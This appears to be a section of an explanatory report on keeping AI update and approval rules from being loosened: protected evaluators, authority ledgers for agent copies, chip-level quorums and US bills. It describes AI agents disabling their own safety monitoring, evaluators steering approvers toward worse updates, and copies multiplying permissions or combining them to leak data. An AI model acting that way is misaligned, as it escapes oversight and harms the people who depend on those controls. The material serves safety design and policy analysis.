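Gong and colleagues set a stricter condition for changes to a system's evaluators or update procedures than for ordinary changes. Only an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace may approve them. For example, a coding agent could propose a new skill, but could not edit the security tests that the skill must pass or widen its own permissions.

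Evaluators need this protection because a system can weaken approval without changing the gate. Gong and colleagues give the example of two proposed updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. Choosing at random gives an average of 20%, but an evaluator that always prefers the worse update raises this to 30%. A human approver could still refuse, but would see only the worse proposal.

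Developers can check for such a shift by keeping old versions of the system and rescoring them with the new evaluator. If the same version gets a better safety score than before, the standard has loosened.

Some products, including Claude Approvals, already prevent a pull request from relaxing the approval rule that applies to it. But someone could first propose a small edit to the policy file and, once that edit takes effect, propose a change that the new policy allows. Changes to the policy file therefore need at least as many human approvals as changes to the most sensitive code it governs.

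Somebody must also be able to change the outside authority, if only to replace an approver who leaves. Keeping a system contained while the mechanisms that authorise its updates are changing is an open problem, according to Gong and colleagues. For now, the practical answer is to keep those mechanisms on separate machines, protected by keys that no agent holds.

An AI system can weaken its own oversight without bad intentions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after misreading routine instructions as permission to do so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company is making monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests of whether they tend to evade it. OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation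 yet. If the agents had lacked the technical access to alter the monitoring, the same misreading would not have weakened it.

### Copies and successors

Software can be copied, but approval rules usually assume that each approver and each agent is a single entity. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows what goes wrong when every copy inherits the original's permissions.

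Suppose an agent may spend 100 units of money. It produces two improved versions, and a reviewer finds that each stays within the original's limits. If both receive the original's permissions, together they can spend 200 units, which nobody approved. After ten rounds in which every version splits in two, 1,024 versions could spend a total of 102,400 units.

Votes multiply in the same way. If an AI reviewer with one vote under a two-out-of-three rule splits into two copies that each keep the vote, the copies can approve a change without anyone else.

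Copies can also combine permissions that are safe separately. One copy might keep permission to read private data while another keeps permission to send files to outside addresses. Together, they could leak the data.

Zhu and Wang propose treating authority as a fixed quantity that all live versions share. A ledger outside the agents' control records how much each version holds. If G is the original grant, S the amount already spent and a₁ to aₙ the amounts held by the n live versions, the ledger enforces

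S + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ G

| Event | If each version inherits everything | If the ledger conserves authority |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with 100 units splits in two | The pair can spend 200 | The pair's shares add up to 100 at most |
| A new version replaces the old one | Both may act if a crash interrupts the switch | The old version loses its authority at the moment the new one gains it |
| A team restores an old version after 60 units are gone | The old version returns with 100 | The restored version gets 40 at most |
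| A person revokes the original's grant | A copy that was offline can return and use its old permission | Every descendant fails the check when it next tries to act |

The ledger also requires a single grant to cover a whole action. To send a private file to an outside address, for example, an agent needs one grant that covers both that kind of file and that destination, so two versions can't combine separate grants to get permission. A new version needs evidence from sources it does not control before it goes live. Reviewers with different names count as one source if the same party controls them all.

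Zhu and Wang ran 32 cases through two implementations, and all 64 decisions matched what they had specified. A separate checker rejected all 28 records they had deliberately corrupted. This is good evidence that the software follows its design on those cases, but weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker. For example, the prototype doesn't verify who is sending a request.

The guarantee also holds only if every important action passes through the checkpoint that consults the ledger. An agent that finds a password in an old file may be able to bypass the checkpoint. A copy of the agent running on somebody else's computer would have no authority under the scheme but could still do whatever that computer allowed.

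### Companies that loosen their own rules

A developer can usually change its approval rule instead of evading it, because it wrote the rule. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments it carried out before changing products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, human assessors had generally had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an instant decision from an AI system. Human review would still be available for new kinds of risk or at the team's request, but would no longer be the default.

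Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for novel and complex issues. However, documents NPR saw showed that it was also considering automating decisions in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The plan's tiers resemble those that supporters of automated review recommend, but Meta could set and change the tiers and judge the results by itself.

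A calculation with invented figures shows why competition pushes companies this way. Suppose human review delays a product by two weeks. The delay costs the company $10 million if its rivals skip review and win its customers, but only $3 million if they wait too. Review also prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which the company would pay $5 million and the public the rest. If its rivals skip review, the company saves $5 million by dropping it too. If all its rivals have to keep review, the company gains $2 million by keeping it. Managers with the same concern for safety would therefore make opposite decisions in the two cases.

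Some companies' policies reflect this competitive pressure. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI publicly discloses the adjustment and judges that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its earlier commitment to pause. But companies sometimes slow down despite the pressure. Amazon reportedly added sign-offs after its outages, and Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work in 2026 at some disadvantage to themselves.

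Giving the rule to a board or trust helps only if the company cannot replace its members. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the authority to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was returning as chief executive and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Anthropic has given a trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, the power to choose some of its directors. In 2023, however, Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as protection in case the experiment failed, but it also allows the company's owners to remove the safeguard.

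The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote in a September letter to the leaders of the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits.

### Putting the quorum into the chip

Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the approval rule into those chips, where no single company or government could change it. They wrote the design for ARIA, a British government research agency. It adds two components to each chip:

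- A guarantee processor, which is a small processor with a published design, watches what the AI chip computes and checks it against a set of rules.
- A secure enclosure around both shows whether anyone has tampered with them. A stronger version would permanently disable the chip if someone broke in.

The rules could change only as follows:

1. The approvers, who might be governments, each sign the new rules with a secret digital key.
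2. The chip's owner loads the rules and the signatures.
3. The guarantee processor compares the signatures with its stored list of approvers. It ignores signatures from anyone else and counts each approver once.
4. If at least m of the n approvers have signed, it installs the new rules. Otherwise the old ones stay in force.
5. To keep running, the chip needs a new licence every few months, and each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that it will accept. Refusing an update therefore works only until the licence runs out.

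An update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Davidad calls this a "quorum to change the quorum". It would let one country or a small group start the system and admit others later without making new chips. Davidad also wants updates to be possible about every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

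The number of signatures needed to change the quorum matters more than any other setting. Suppose there are five approvers and ordinary updates need three. If three can also change the quorum, they can remove the other two and control all later decisions. If changing it takes all five, any one of them can block every reform, including a repair to a badly designed voting rule. Requiring four prevents three approvers from taking control and one from blocking reform, though two acting together can still block it.

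#### What the chips could enforce

The chips could block training runs above a certain size unless they included specified safety tests, or keep a new model's weights encrypted until the model passed those tests. They could also make it harder to split a large run into small ones. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the chips halt any run at 10²⁶ operations and accept outside data only after a three-month delay, so nobody can quickly feed the result of one run into the next. Reaching 10²⁷ operations would then take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

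The design suits rules about large amounts of computation. It would do little about a one-line edit to a system prompt, because following a bad instruction takes about as much computation as following a good one.

#### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that a basic enclosure, which reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, could be ready in one to three years. They estimated that building the components into the chips themselves would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, with one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in advanced AI work. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would therefore finish between the summer of 2030 and the autumn of 2034, which would be too late if dangerous systems arrive within a year or two. Changes to the software already built into existing chips would be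 quicker, but easier to defeat.

#### The risk of abuse

Whoever holds the keys to the world's AI chips has a great deal of power. A group of governments could slow down the chips of a country they disliked, or ban a kind of model that mainly a rival uses. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take this objection seriously and suggest several protections, each with a drawback:

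- Every major power could have a veto over new rules. The approver most willing to accept risk would then decide how strict the rules could be.
- If the approvers could not agree on new rules before the old ones expired, a majority could extend the old ones, so that no single power could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. With three approvers, however, two could still use that threat against the third.
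- The chips could always allow small computations, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. This would be very hard to build into early versions.
- The rules could forbid certain future rules. But engineers would have to define something like "unfair to one country" precisely enough for a processor to check it.

The most dangerous failure would be for one country to secretly learn to free its own chips from the rules and then veto any change that would help the others catch up. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to major powers. They lean toward a weaker arrangement in which the chips only provide proof of what they have been used for. Each country would remain physically able to break the agreement, so if one cheated, the others could respond at once.

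A simple model of theirs shows when a country would want to leave. Staying in the agreement is worth 1. Leaving first starts a race, which is worth

W × (1 − p) × q

where W is the value of winning, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and q is the leaver's chance of winning if it doesn't. With W = 1.5, p = 10% and q = 75%, leaving is worth 1.01, almost exactly the same as staying. Quick detection would lower q and make staying the better choice. But Aarne and Petrie accept that a country might value winning far more than this. At W = 3 and q = 60%, it would stay only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 44%. The quorum in the chip therefore depends on governments believing that a race would be very dangerous.

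### Three bills in Congress

A law can stop companies from relaxing their own rules, and the US Congress had three serious proposals before it by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ on who tests a model and when it needs permission:

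| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Government's decision | It can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | It must approve an advanced model before release | It sets standards that models must meet, and can block a release |
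| When testing must happen | Not specified in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Before release | Before a model is used inside the company or outside it |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised bill, without the Republican who co-led the original | New bill in the Senate | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

The difference between approving and blocking matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Under the MONITOR Act, a model that nobody has examined stays unreleased, but it could go ahead where the government can only block releases.

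The SAFE AI Act would also cover how AI is built. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The bill comes closer than the other two to the red line that scientists proposed in Beijing. But the draft would allow rather than require CAISI to impose such limits, so a later head of the agency could relax them without asking Congress.

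The SAFE AI Act has also made the least progress through Congress. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on 19 November, and the discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. If METR's measured time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

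#### Who can loosen the law

Governments, like companies, can rewrite their rules, though usually more slowly and in public. The European Union amended its AI Act in July 2026, before the Act's human oversight duty took effect. Presidential orders are easier to reverse than legislation. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. A later administration could drop that approach in a day, but it would need Congress to repeal a law.

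None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so those laws would remain in force if Congress or CAISI later weakened the federal rules. Some authority would therefore be unaffected by the change, as Gong and colleagues want for software.

Companies also try to shape the laws that will bind them. Lawmakers depend on companies for technical knowledge, so a company can influence an approval rule before anyone votes on it. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. This is one commentator's reading of a leaked draft.

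#### Changes that the bills may miss

The MONITOR Act's licence applies to release, so a company could use a powerful model for its own research, or to train the next one, before it needed permission. Davidson and colleagues fear that a chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model at this stage. The SAFE AI Act would address the problem more directly by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally.

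Smaller changes are harder for any of the bills to cover. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three focus on testing, licensing or blocking models, and none sets up approval for each change to a system already in use. The 2025 edits to Grok's prompt and the 2026 changes that made Claude Code worse involved no new model. An agent that rewrote its own instructions or switched off an alarm wouldn't involve one either. CAISI might cover some of these cases if it chose to apply its power to require human oversight to them.

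A regulator would first have to know that such changes were happening. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a framework, published in October by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models. Disclosure would help officials decide which changes should need their approval, though it would not itself give them the power to approve or reject any.
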